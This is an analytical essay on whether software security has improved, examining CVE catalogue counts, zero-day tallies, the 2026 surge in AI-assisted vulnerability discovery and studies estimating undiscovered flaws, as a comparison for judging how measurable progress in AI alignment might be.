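# Measuring whether software security is improving, and whether AI alignment could be measured the same way

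## What would it mean for software security to improve?

Software security is the work of building and maintaining programs so that nobody can make them break the rules their owners set, for instance to read another user's files or take over the machine. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a report on security metrics for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, dates the field to the 1970s at the earliest. Break-ins are still routine. People don't agree on whether software has become more secure, partly because they mean different things by "more secure" and partly because nobody can measure most of those things directly.

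The question also matters to AI alignment researchers, who look for ways to increase alignment and to check it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it.

One way to guess how long alignment research will take is to look at how long other hard problems took. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that rocketry up to and including the Apollo programme took about three and a half million. Both figures came from a language model, so they are rough. Those efforts did reach their goals, since steam engines had a tolerable safety record by about 1900 and astronauts walked on the Moon. People who suspect that alignment has no such end point tend to compare it to computer security instead. *Security Mindset*,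 an essay by a practitioner who has attacked and defended systems professionally since 2000, rates alignment as probably several orders of magnitude harder than software security, which the industry has not managed either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also draw the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *IABIED Book Review* summarises it, designers in both fields have to guard against an intelligent adversary who is looking for flaws, as well as against ordinary errors. The review also reports the objection that neural networks do not behave like other engineered systems. An engineer can often swap two nearby layers of a model and lose little performance, while a cryptographic protocol with a part missing usually fails.

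Even if the analogy holds, "decades of work have not ended insecurity" is consistent with two very different histories. Programmers may still make exploitable mistakes about as often as they did in 1995, in which case the work achieved little. Or software may now be far harder to break, but attackers have multiplied and improved fast enough to cancel the gain. The first history should make someone forecasting alignment much more pessimistic than the second.

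### The life of one flaw

Suppose that in 2016 a programmer at a company that makes office routers writes the code that reads a device's name from the network. The code sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name and never checks whether the name fits. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and someone who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the router run their own instructions. A mistake like this, which lets someone break the software's security rules, is called a **vulnerability**, or flaw. Nobody at the company notices it, and the router ships to 200,000 offices.

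For seven years the flaw is in every one of those offices but appears in no statistics. In 2023 a freelance researcher finds it. Someone else may have found it in 2019 and kept quiet, but she can't tell. She can report it to the manufacturer, which may pay her a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws so that the developer can fix them. Or she can offer it to an exploit broker, a company that buys ways of breaking into systems and resells them, mostly to governments.

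Besides the flaw, the broker wants an **exploit**, which is working code or a procedure that uses one or more vulnerabilities to break into a system. How long an exploit takes to build depends a good deal on the router's **mitigations**, which are defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. For example, if the router shuffles its memory layout every time it starts, the overlong name still spills over, but the attacker no longer knows where in memory to aim and may need another flaw that reveals the layout. When no single flaw gives the access the attacker wants, the attacker may use several exploits in sequence, called an exploit chain.

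She sells the exploit, and an intelligence agency uses it against a few dozen offices. The flaw has now been exploited in the wild, meaning in real attacks rather than in a test or demonstration. It is also a **zero-day**, a vulnerability for which no patch (a correction from the manufacturer) is public. Some people use the term more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, counts only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public. If the agency had bought the exploit and never used it, the router's flaw would still be a zero-day in the broad sense, but Google would not count it.

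Eleven months later, an administrator notices strange traffic and calls the manufacturer. The company publishes a patch, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The flaw is now an **n-day**, meaning that it has been disclosed and patched but is still open on systems that nobody has updated. Attackers who didn't know about it can now read about it. Two years later, 30,000 of the routers still run the old code.

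In *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues modelled this sort of story and applied the model to some 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1996 and 2008. The model has six events: creation, discovery, availability of an exploit, disclosure, availability of a patch, and installation of the patch. The order differs from flaw to flaw. The router's exploit came before disclosure, but exploits often come after it, and sometimes a patch is available before anyone has publicly described the flaw.

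The events divide the risk into three periods. Between discovery and disclosure, only an unknown group knows of the flaw, and they may be criminals or researchers helping the manufacturer. Between disclosure and patch, everyone knows, and users can at best work around the problem. (The router skipped this period because its disclosure and patch came on the same day.) After the patch, the risk lasts until the user installs it, and this is the only period whose length the user controls. Some machines are updated within hours and others never, so Frei and colleagues treat the installation date as a distribution.

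Two of the six events are hard to date. The date a flaw was created is typically unknown, and the date it was discovered usually stays private until after disclosure. So there can be no public record of a flaw for most of its life, including the period when it does the most harm.

### Four meanings of "more secure"

Someone who claims that software has become more secure might mean any of these:

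- the software in use contains fewer flaws;
- exploiting the flaws takes more work;
- fewer attacks succeed;
- attacks do less damage.

These measures need not improve together. Suppose the router company brings out a new model with twice as much code and much better mitigations. The old model had 25 flaws and the new one has 40. Building an exploit used to take a week and now takes a skilled team four months. Petty criminals give up, and successful break-ins fall from 500 a year to 60. But the remaining attackers are well funded and go after hospitals, and yearly losses climb from $5 million to $30 million. The new router is more secure when measured by the work needed to build an exploit or the number of successful attacks, but less secure when measured by flaws or damage.

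Real figures also diverge. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) sorts security indicators into threat, vulnerability and consequence. It cites a finding by the analysis firm Chainalysis about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In 2024 the number of victims was at or near a record, but the gangs' total revenue fell by 35 percent, partly because more victims refused to pay. Whether that was a good year depends on whether one counts attacks or money, and neither measure is closely related to the quality of code.

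Scott argues that improvement should mean less damage, because reducing harm is the purpose of security policy and every other measure matters only through some theory, usually an untested one, about how it affects harm. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's 2021 review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, warns that a focus on harms alone "breeds fatalism". Harm depends on how many attackers there are and how much a victim exposes to them, as well as on how good the defences are. In studies that ignore attackers and exposure, organisations that spend more on security, or that apply updates, appear to suffer *more* break-ins, probably because organisations with more to steal, such as banks, attract more attackers and also buy more protection. Woods and Böhme found that when studies account for threat and exposure, measures of security do help to explain who suffers a compromise.

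Scott's position makes sense for a government deciding where to spend money, but it is less suited to the comparison with alignment. Damage can grow because hospitals, banks and power stations do more of their work on computers, even if every program is as secure as before. A forecaster of alignment wants to learn from security whether the people who build complicated systems got better at building them, so the number of flaws and how hard they are to exploit are more relevant.

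### Why nobody observes any of the four directly

In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and two co-authors posed questions that any company's head of security should be able to answer, including "Am I better off than this time last year?" Scott thinks they are as hard to answer today as they were then. In 2024 US congressional auditors complained that the national cybersecurity strategy had no measures of outcomes. The White House office in charge replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

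For flaws, the number that matters is the stock of flaws, meaning all the vulnerabilities in the software in use, whether or not anyone has found them. The published count includes only flaws that someone found and reported. A high count can therefore come from careless programmers or from diligent searchers, and Scott describes the count as a vague blend of the two.

People who build exploits know how much work it takes to exploit a flaw, but they mostly keep that information to themselves. Frei and colleagues thought it unlikely that criminals would ever share data about their operations, and found manufacturers reluctant to publish much about how they handle flaws internally.

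Successful attacks are also hard to count, because victims may not notice them. A thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management product in late March, and nobody discovered it until December. Any count of successful attacks made during those nine months would have missed one of the most serious intrusions of the decade. Attacks on routers and security appliances are harder to detect because most of these devices do not run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Charrier and colleagues therefore think that the 14 zero-days they recorded in such devices in 2025 probably understate the real number.

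The data on damage are the worst of all. For 2022, the International Monetary Fund put reported losses from cyber incidents at around $5 billion, while the FBI put them at $10.3 billion for the United States alone. Scott collects other estimates for the same year of $42.8 billion, $6.9 trillion, $7.08 trillion and $8.4 trillion, so the largest estimate is more than a thousand times the smallest. The sources use different methods and even different definitions of a cyber incident. Better records do not seem close. Of the nearly two hundred incident reports from American companies that Scott could find, only seven gave a cost.

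That leaves indirect evidence. Woods and Böhme treat security as a latent factor, a quantity that people can know only through its effects on things they can count. A doctor similarly infers an infection from a patient's temperature, and in both cases the indicator can change for other reasons. The main indicators correspond roughly to the four meanings as follows.

| Indicator | What people use it to track | What else moves it |
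|---|---|---|
| Published flaw counts | Flaws in the software in use | How many people search, and what they choose to record |
| Estimates of undiscovered flaws | Flaws in the software in use | The assumptions behind the estimate |
| Prices of zero-day exploits | Work needed to exploit flaws | The number of buyers and their budgets |
| Time and skill needed to build an exploit | Work needed to exploit flaws | Better tools, and which target the builder picks |
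| Yearly tallies of zero-days caught in use | Successful attacks | How well defenders look and how well attackers hide |
| Estimates of losses | Damage | Definitions, and how much of the economy runs on software |

### Three tests for an indicator

**An indicator should move when security changes.** Many don't do this reliably. For years the US standards institute NIST advised organisations to require complicated passwords and make users change them often. A statistician could have tracked the share of organisations that complied and reported its rise as progress. Meanwhile, as Scott recounts, users rotated through near-copies of their old passwords, and attackers compiled lists of predictable tricks, such as putting "123!" at the end. The indicator would have risen while accounts became easier to break into. An indicator can also fail by staying the same when security improves. The invented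 router company made exploits many times harder to build, but a count of its flaws would not reflect that.

**Does the indicator stay the same when only scrutiny or demand changes?** Scrutiny here means the total effort, human and automated, that goes into looking for vulnerabilities. If twice as many people searched for flaws for a year while no code changed, reports of flaws would go up, but security, in the sense of how many flaws the software contains, would stay the same. Similarly, if three more governments decided to buy exploits, prices would rise even though exploits were no harder to build. An indicator that fails this test may still be useful, because someone who knew how much searching or buying went on could try to correct for it, but usually nobody has recorded this.

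**Is it comparable across decades?** The argument about alignment rests on a claim about decades of effort, so a series that is reliable for only three years is of little help. Many series don't keep the same form even that long. Much of the public data comes from companies' annual reports, and Scott points out that a company can withdraw its old reports or stop issuing new ones. Past figures also change as researchers discover old attacks. For example, Google's count of zero-days for 2023 was 97 when Healey and Jain quoted it, and Charrier and colleagues now give it as 100.

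A harder problem is that the software and the attacks on it change over the period being measured. Use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, made up about half of the memory-safety flaws that Microsoft patched in 2015 but only 15 percent in 2022. Anyone who had chosen in 2015 to track only these flaws would have seen a large improvement, even though almost every other kind of memory-safety flaw in Microsoft's figures became more common over the same years.

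## Do rising counts of published flaws mean software is getting worse?

The count of published flaws is the easiest indicator to get. Anyone can download it, and it goes back to 1999, when the CVE catalogue started. The catalogue gained 14,287 entries in all of 2020, and 12,087 in the first three weeks of November 2026 alone. If those numbers tracked the flaws in the software people use, software would have become far more dangerous in six years. Whether the numbers track those flaws depends on how entries get into the catalogue.

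### How a flaw gets its number

Only approved organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can add an entry. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research group that mostly tracks AI progress, describes the typical CNA as either the maker of the affected product or an outside security research organisation. The invented router company could become a CNA and number the flaws in its own products. Otherwise, a researcher who found a flaw would have to go to a CNA with a wider remit, such as MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the catalogue.

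Two mistakes usually get separate numbers if the developer could fix one without fixing the other, but this rule leaves room for judgement. Suppose the router's programmer copied the code with the missing length check into five other places. The company could publish six entries, or one about missing length checks, and the router would be equally easy to break into either way.

A CVE entry can contain very little information. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds what administrators need to act on each entry, mainly a severity score from 0 to 10 and a machine-readable list of the affected products. Its staff can no longer keep up with this work. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story on disclosure figures from Google and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that yearly submissions to the database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and by another third in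 the first quarter of 2026. In 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. Unanalysed entries still add to the count, but an administrator who searches the database by product may never see them.

### The yearly series

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each year used to be small by today's standards. Frei and colleagues modelled about 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1996 and 2008, or about 2,000 a year. The following totals for recent years are sums of Epoch AI's monthly figures.

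| Year | Entries published | Critical severity | Share with no severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | 471 | 64% |
| 2021 | 19,862 | 758 | 58% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | 1,656 | 41% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | 2,341 | 20% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | 3,759 | 6% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 3,986 | 6% |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 | 10,961 | 5% |

The biggest jump before 2026 came in 2024, and much of it came from a change in who assigned the numbers. In February of that year the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, became a CNA. They began to number thousands of bug fixes that they had copied back into older versions of the kernel. They published about 4,450 entries in 2024, equal to nearly two fifths of the catalogue's rise over 2023. The developers had fixed bugs like these for years without numbering them, and many of the 2024 entries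 describe fixes from 2021 and 2022, so the increase does not mean that the kernel had gained 4,450 new flaws.

### How the count can rise while flaws run out

Suppose the software in use contains 10,000 flaws, and in one year searchers find 2 percent of them. The catalogue gains 200 entries, and developers fix all 200, leaving 9,800 flaws. The next year nobody writes any new flaws, but scrutiny quadruples, so searchers find 8 percent of the remaining flaws, or 784. If developers fix those too, the number of flaws has fallen from 10,000 to 9,016 over the two years, even though the yearly published count has nearly quadrupled.

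The count of published flaws is the total number of flaws multiplied by the fraction that searchers find, and the public sees only the count. A reader who knew about the 784 entries and wrongly assumed that searchers still found 2 percent of flaws would conclude that the total had grown to 39,200.

Programmers also write new flaws, which makes the count even harder to interpret. Suppose they had added 1,000 at the start of the second year. Searchers would then have found 8 percent of 10,800, or 864, leaving 9,936 at the end of the year, more than the 9,800 that existed before the addition. Without the new flaws, searchers would have found 784 and the stock would have shrunk. These counts differ by about 10 percent, and changes in the number of searchers or the quality of their tools easily move a real count by more than that, so nobody could tell from the counts alone whether the stock was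 growing or shrinking.

The example simplifies by treating all flaws as equally easy to find, though searchers presumably find the easy ones first, and by assuming that every fix reaches every user. Dropping these assumptions would not make the count of published flaws a better guide to how many remain.

### 2026 as a test

In 2026, scrutiny rose sharply within a few months because AI systems became good at finding flaws. The number of published flaws doubled, but the extra entries came from two sources, and the first had little to do with AI.

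From January to April 2026, the growth came mostly from changes in record-keeping. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) breaks the entries down by CNA. GitHub, the code-hosting company, went from 785 entries in those months of 2025 to 4,313 in 2026. It had expanded the team that curates its own list of flaws in open-source software, and that team was working through old items that had never had a CVE number. VulnCheck, a security firm that numbers flaws no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together the two added 4,339 entries. In Epoch AI's table, the whole catalogue grew by 4,324 over the same period, so the increases and decreases at all other CNAs cancelled out almost exactly.

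Patchstack, which assigns numbers to flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, numbered 43 percent fewer of them. That doesn't mean WordPress add-ons became 43 percent safer in a year, and the rise at GitHub doesn't mean software became less safe by the same proportion. In May the count was 46 percent above Gamblin's baseline forecast, but he concluded that the underlying rate of software defects had not risen by that much in four months. He thought that the number of newly discovered flaws was growing, but more slowly than the number of entries, and that AI had found less than 1 percent of the total.

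That changed over the summer. On 7 April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find vulnerabilities on its own, and had given selected companies access so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Large developers then began to publish far more fixes than ever before. Business Standard (2026) reported some of the July figures. Oracle's update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. An update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11 in the equivalent 2025 update.

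Google's own staff reported 401 of those 433 flaws. Outsiders reported the other 32, which is still almost three times the previous year's total. Google could have fixed the 401 without any outsider knowing they existed, so most of the count results from the company's decision to look for flaws and publish them.

Firefox is the best case for checking whether these developers were also catching up on paperwork, as GitHub was. Mozilla, which makes the browser, already tested it by fuzzing, or feeding it huge amounts of malformed input and watching for crashes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), Mozilla's engineers built a system on top of its fuzzing that let AI models search the code, and used it to find and fix 271 bugs for the release of Firefox 150. Gamblin describes these as legacy bugs, meaning that they were already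 in the code. Firefox had been professionally tested for years, but a better search method still found hundreds more flaws. Fixing them made Firefox users safer, even though the count of published flaws rose.

The Firefox case also shows how loosely CVE entries correspond to flaws. Mozilla published 176 CVE entries across all its products in the first four months of 2026. Firefox 150, released in April, included 271 fixes from this effort alone, so at least 95 of those bugs cannot have had their own entry.

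A separate analysis by Epoch AI (2026) excludes most of the clerical growth by counting only high- and critical-severity flaws numbered by 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux kernel developers. GitHub is included for flaws in its own products, but not for its backlog of flaws in other people's software. Before April 2026, these organisations had never published more than about 490 severe flaws in a month. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase and that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain some of the rest. Both are forms of scrutiny, so their relative shares matter little for judging whether software is getting worse.

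I doubt that worse software alone explains the rise in 2026. The catalogue gained 4,275 entries in January and 17,004 in October. If scrutiny and recording habits had stayed the same, the stock of flaws would have had to quadruple in nine months, even though most of the software people used in October was already running in January. AI assistants now write a lot of code, and some of it is bad, so it is quite possible that the stock grew somewhat, as in the second version of the example. The 2026 figures can't exclude this.

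Forecasts for 2026 were too low for the same reason. In February, FIRST published a median forecast of 59,427 entries for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, using Gamblin's revised model. The total passed 100,000 in November, and if the autumn's pace continues, the year will end at roughly 123,000, above the top of the February interval. The revised model projected 5,784 entries for October, about a third of the number published. Gamblin had warned that it assumed CNAs would keep publishing as they had up to April. The model was trained on past counts, which can reflect how these organisations usually publish but contained no information about what Anthropic would release or how many companies would use it.

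(Press coverage made the June revision sound larger than it was. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, put an overshoot of 46.3 percent next to the February median of 59,427. The percentage comes from Gamblin's monthly baseline, which adds up to only 43,757 for the year. Measured against the median that FIRST announced, the revision was an increase of 11 percent.)

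### Why the totals disagree

Even the number of entries published in 2025 varies by source. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 47,801. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 48,150, taken from CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the catalogue, while The Stack reported 48,185 from an earlier analysis by Gamblin. FIRST counted 49,972, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). The small differences among the first three figures are probably due to entries that CNAs withdrew after publishing them, which would make later counts of the same year slightly lower. FIRST's higher figure suggests a different rule about what to include.

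These gaps are under 5 percent and hardly matter for a series that doubles. The gaps between running totals for 2026 are also small. The NVD had recorded 45,207 flaws by 27 July, and Epoch AI's table lists 44,661 for January to July. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, and Epoch AI had counted 100,928 a week later. That difference is about what a week at that month's pace would add.

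Monthly growth figures are less robust. Google's threat researchers, whose figures Greig reports, counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, so their count roughly doubled. Epoch AI counted 4,275 and 12,252, so its count nearly tripled. The two series would give quite different estimates of how much AI had sped up discovery.

*What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) compares the CVE catalogue with VulnDB, a database that includes every CVE entry along with flaws from other sources. Despite its broader coverage, VulnDB recorded 44,146 vulnerabilities for 2025, about 4,000 fewer than the catalogue. One reason is that CVE entries published in 2025 can describe flaws disclosed years earlier. The year in a CVE number doesn't reliably identify these older flaws, because no rule ties it to the year of disclosure. GitHub's backlog also added older flaws to the 2026 count,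 on a larger scale.

### What never reaches the catalogue

VulnDB also lists more than 116,000 flaws that have no CVE number, so the CVE catalogue is an incomplete list of known flaws, even though its count for a single year overstates that year's new discoveries.

Some kinds of software hardly appear in the catalogue. When a company fixes a flaw in a service that runs on its own servers, such as webmail, customers have nothing to install, and the company often publishes no entry. As more software has moved from people's own machines to companies' servers, more flaws have gone unlisted, which would lower the count even if programmers were as careless as before. Nobody will catalogue the flaws in small programs that people generate with an AI assistant, use for a week and throw away, another gap that Help Net Security points out.

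Published counts also lag behind discoveries. Anthropic claimed that by 22 May its partners and staff had used Mythos Preview to identify more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity bugs, not all of them publicly reported. By 9 November, VulnCheck had found 442 CVE entries for the year that credited Anthropic, around 0.5 percent of the total. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a company that finds a flaw with Anthropic's model may credit its own engineers, and the 10,000 figure is Anthropic's own. Still, much of the difference is probably flaws that have been found but not yet confirmed, fixed or announced.

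People have to do that work, so the count varies with their availability. Gamblin found that 43 percent of the entries in early 2026 came out on a Tuesday or Wednesday and only 8 percent at weekends. Help Net Security reports FIRST's view that a dip in the count often means people were ill or on holiday. Overloaded developers also change how flaws are reported. Since 26 October the project behind curl, a data-transfer tool built into very many other programs, has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Cornelißen notes that more than 90 percent of the reports the project had received in recent years were below high severity. The change is therefore likely to affect how many reports become entries.

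### The case for the counts

*Vulnerability Trends* (Kuhn and Johnson, 2010) uses data from the NVD to address the question "Are we as an industry making progress?" The NVD was a reasonable source because no other public record of flaws covered so many products over so many years, and in 2010 its staff still tried to analyse everything it received.

The worked example also gives an argument in favour of yearly counts. Suppose that scrutiny stays at 8 percent a year for a long time and programmers write 500 new flaws every year. The stock will settle at 6,250, because 8 percent of 6,250 is 500, so searchers find as many flaws each year as programmers add. If the stock is larger, searchers find more than 500 and it shrinks; if it is smaller, they find fewer and it grows. With scrutiny at 2 percent, the stock would settle at 25,000, but the yearly count would still be 500. So if scrutiny holds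 steady for long enough, the count measures how many new flaws programmers write each year, which is very close to what a forecaster of alignment wants to know.

But the count approaches its resting level slowly. At 8 percent a year, the gap between them halves about every eight years, and at 2 percent it takes 34. Scrutiny has never stayed constant for nearly that long. Each time it rises, searchers find more old flaws, and the count goes up for reasons unrelated to current programming. As far as one can tell from cases like Firefox, this largely explains the surge of 2026.

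Falling counts are more informative than rising ones. If searchers work at least as hard as before, with tools at least as good, and still find fewer flaws in a product for several years, the product has probably improved. For example, if Mozilla kept running equally strong AI searches on Firefox after 2026 and found 150 bugs, then 60, then 20 in successive years, it would have much better evidence of progress than CVE totals have ever provided. Mozilla would also need to publish how much searching it did, which developers rarely do.

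The kinds of flaws listed can also be informative, even when their number is not. The Stack notes that the 2025 entries included more than 8,000 cases of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. Programmers have known about this mistake for decades and can easily avoid it. More searching may explain why the catalogue now lists so many cases, but at least that many had to exist to be found. This supports the pessimistic history of software security, in which people go on making old mistakes, though it doesn't show whether they make them less often than before.

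F5 Labs argues that a rising number of entries helps defenders, because administrators can only patch flaws they have heard of. I think this is right about any single flaw, provided that a patch exists and people install it. This is a reason to want more entries, but we can learn little from it about how many flaws remain.

### Can anyone correct the counts?

The world runs far more software than it did in 1999, so the count of published flaws would have risen even if programmers had stayed equally careful. An obvious correction is to divide the count by the amount of code. In the earlier example of two invented routers, the old one has 25 flaws and the new one has 40 in twice as much code. Flaws per line fell by a fifth, so the programmers improved, although a customer who buys the new router gets 15 more flaws. For a comparison with alignment, flaws per line is the better figure.

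Measuring known flaws per line of code has two defects. Outsiders don't know how much code most companies have, so a total for all the software in use would be a guess. Worse, the number of known flaws per line depends on how much people search for flaws, just as the raw count does. Firefox grew little between releases, so dividing by its size would leave the 2026 jump in known flaws almost exactly as large.

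The other common correction is to count only severe flaws. This helps exclude the many trivial entries. Gamblin estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck would need urgent attention. But the number of critical entries also depends on how many entries are given a severity score. In Epoch AI's table, critical entries rose more than eightfold, from 471 in 2020 to 3,986 in 2025, while all entries rose a little more than threefold. Most of this apparent deterioration comes from more entries being scored. In the records Epoch AI uses, 64 percent of the 2020 entries have no severity score, against 6 percent of the 2025 entries. Among entries that do have a score, the critical share was 9.3 percent in 2020 and 8.9 percent in 2025.

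The share of flaws rated critical also depends on who scores them. Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score where there is one, so a product's maker often rates its own mistakes. On that basis, critical flaws rose from 8 percent of all entries in 2025 to 11 percent in 2026. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), which draws partly on NVD data, reports that the critical share has roughly halved as the total has grown. The two may cover different years, but a measure that can rise or halve depending on the source is a poor basis for claims about progress. Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI's first analysis of the summer's severe flaws put June at more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Revisions to the 2025 entries then raised that record from about 440 to about 490, and the figure became "more than 3×".

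Counting only severe flaws also doesn't correct for increased scrutiny. Between January and October 2026, entries rated high or critical rose from 2,035 a month to 8,491, slightly faster than the total. AI systems evidently find serious flaws at least as readily as minor ones.

Dividing the number of published flaws by the effort spent looking for them would work better, but doing this for the whole catalogue would require adding up the hours and computing time of thousands of companies and freelance researchers, including searches that found nothing. This is easier for a single product whose developers keep dated copies of all their code, and researchers have tried it with the operating system OpenBSD.

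## Can the number of undiscovered flaws be estimated?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that finding and reporting flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers. If a program contains so many flaws that removing a few hundred makes no real difference, most of the effort spent finding them achieves little, and some of it does harm because announcing a flaw also tells attackers about it.

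Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about in a popular program. If she announces it, attackers will break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch, causing $10 million of damage. If she keeps quiet, there is no damage unless someone else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumes that any later finder is an attacker who first uses the flaw in secret. Suppose these secret attacks cause $2 million of damage, and the same $10 million follows once the flaw becomes public. The expected cost of silence is then $12 million times the probability that someone rediscovers the flaw, so announcing it costs less only if that probability is above 10/12, or 83 percent.

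The probability that a given flaw will be found depends on how many flaws the program has. If a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and searchers will find 300 of them over its lifetime, each flaw has a 30 percent chance of being found. If it has 100,000 flaws and searchers still find only 300, the chance is 0.3 percent. Rescorla therefore needed to know whether searchers were substantially reducing the number of flaws left. He looked for a falling rate of discovery in releases that now changed only through patches.

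His data came from ICAT, the forerunner of the NVD. He dated each flaw by the release of the oldest affected version on record, which left him with 1,391 usable flaws. He examined four operating system releases separately, including Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39 flaws). Neither a fitted straight line nor a fitted decay curve showed a significant decline in discoveries for any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

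To make the strongest case for depletion, Rescorla then pooled all the flaws, although he knew that this exaggerated the decline. A program released in 2000 can't have had a five-year-old flaw of its own by 2002, so old flaws would be scarce in the pooled data even if searching didn't deplete them. Even so, the decline was slow. He gives the flaws' half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted curve implies 2.8.

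This is weak evidence that the stock of undiscovered flaws wasn't shrinking. With only 39 flaws spread over about three years, random variation could hide even a large decline. Rescorla claimed only that he couldn't rule out a constant rate, and he asked for better records.

### Dating the flaws in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's result using the code history of OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

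They merged five lists of flaws reported between May 1998, when version 2.3 came out, and November 2005. For each flaw, they found the repair in the record of code changes, then read older versions by hand to find the first release that contained the faulty code. In doubtful cases they chose the earliest possible release. They treated a flaw as ending when it was first reported or first repaired, whichever came sooner. They counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one, for a total of 140.

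Of these, 87, or 62 percent, were already in version 2.3. Old code contained most of the flaws because it made up most of the system. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 2.3, so the large share of old flaws doesn't mean that the early programmers were more careless.

Searchers took at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3 to report half of its flaws. The true figure must be higher if any flaws remained in 2005, because each new discovery moves the halfway point later. But reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven engineering models of products that fail less often as people repair them, and one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day (one every 20 days) to 0.024 (one every 42 days).

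The same model implies that searchers had found 67.6 percent of the flaws in version 2.3, so the total was about 129 and about 42 were still undiscovered. If so, the halfway point was the 65th flaw, which was reported more than four years after the release.

The reliability of this estimate depends mainly on how hard people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter warn that the reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. If effort on the old code had halved between the two periods, reports would have fallen by about as much as they did, even if there were just as many flaws left to find. They also counted some bundles of fixes from outside suppliers as single flaws, which they thought might make the decline look steeper. However, their method does not account for security improvements from new mitigations in OpenBSD, such as randomised memory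 allocation.

The estimate of 42 is less reliable than the finding that the rate of discovery fell. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had found that depletion began sooner and went faster, a result that the larger 2006 dataset corrected. In his doctoral dissertation, Ozment stopped fitting such models to data in which one discovery can lead to another, as when someone finds a bad section of code and reports several flaws in it. He still found that the rate of discovery in OpenBSD was falling.

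The study can't show whether OpenBSD's programmers made fewer mistakes in new code, which would interest alignment forecasters more. Releases had between 0 and 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines, and most had only a handful of flaws in total. The release with the highest rate, 2.4, had added software for encrypting network traffic, which probably led more people to search it for flaws.

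### How long flaws stay in the code

Tracing the origins of flaws by hand takes so long that it suits only small studies. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, wrote a program that starts from the repair of a flaw and uses the project's history to estimate when the flaw entered the code. They checked the program against flaws whose origins people had already traced, and its estimates were accurate on average, though they could be far off for a single flaw.

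They applied it to 11 open-source projects with 5,914 CVE entries. The average flaw had been in the code for about four years when someone fixed it. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, to nearly eight in the programming language PHP and almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic.

The average age of discovered flaws depends less on scrutiny than their number does. It is fairly robust to more searching of the same kind, but not to better searching. Suppose that searchers find 100 flaws in a year, half of them one year old and half seven years old, so that the average age is four. If twice as many people search in the same way, they find 200 flaws, but the average age is still four. If a new tool then finds another 100 flaws that are all ten years old, the average rises to six, even though the code has not become worse.

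Lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year across the whole dataset, though in Firefox they stayed flat or fell slightly. One encouraging explanation is that programmers now write few new flaws, so a growing share of those found are left over from the past. The other is that programmers write flaws as fast as ever and the flaws age along with the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the second is more likely. If new flaws had become rare, young flaws should have made up a shrinking share of those fixed, and the distribution of ages should have changed shape. Instead, it stretched towards higher ages but remained exponential.

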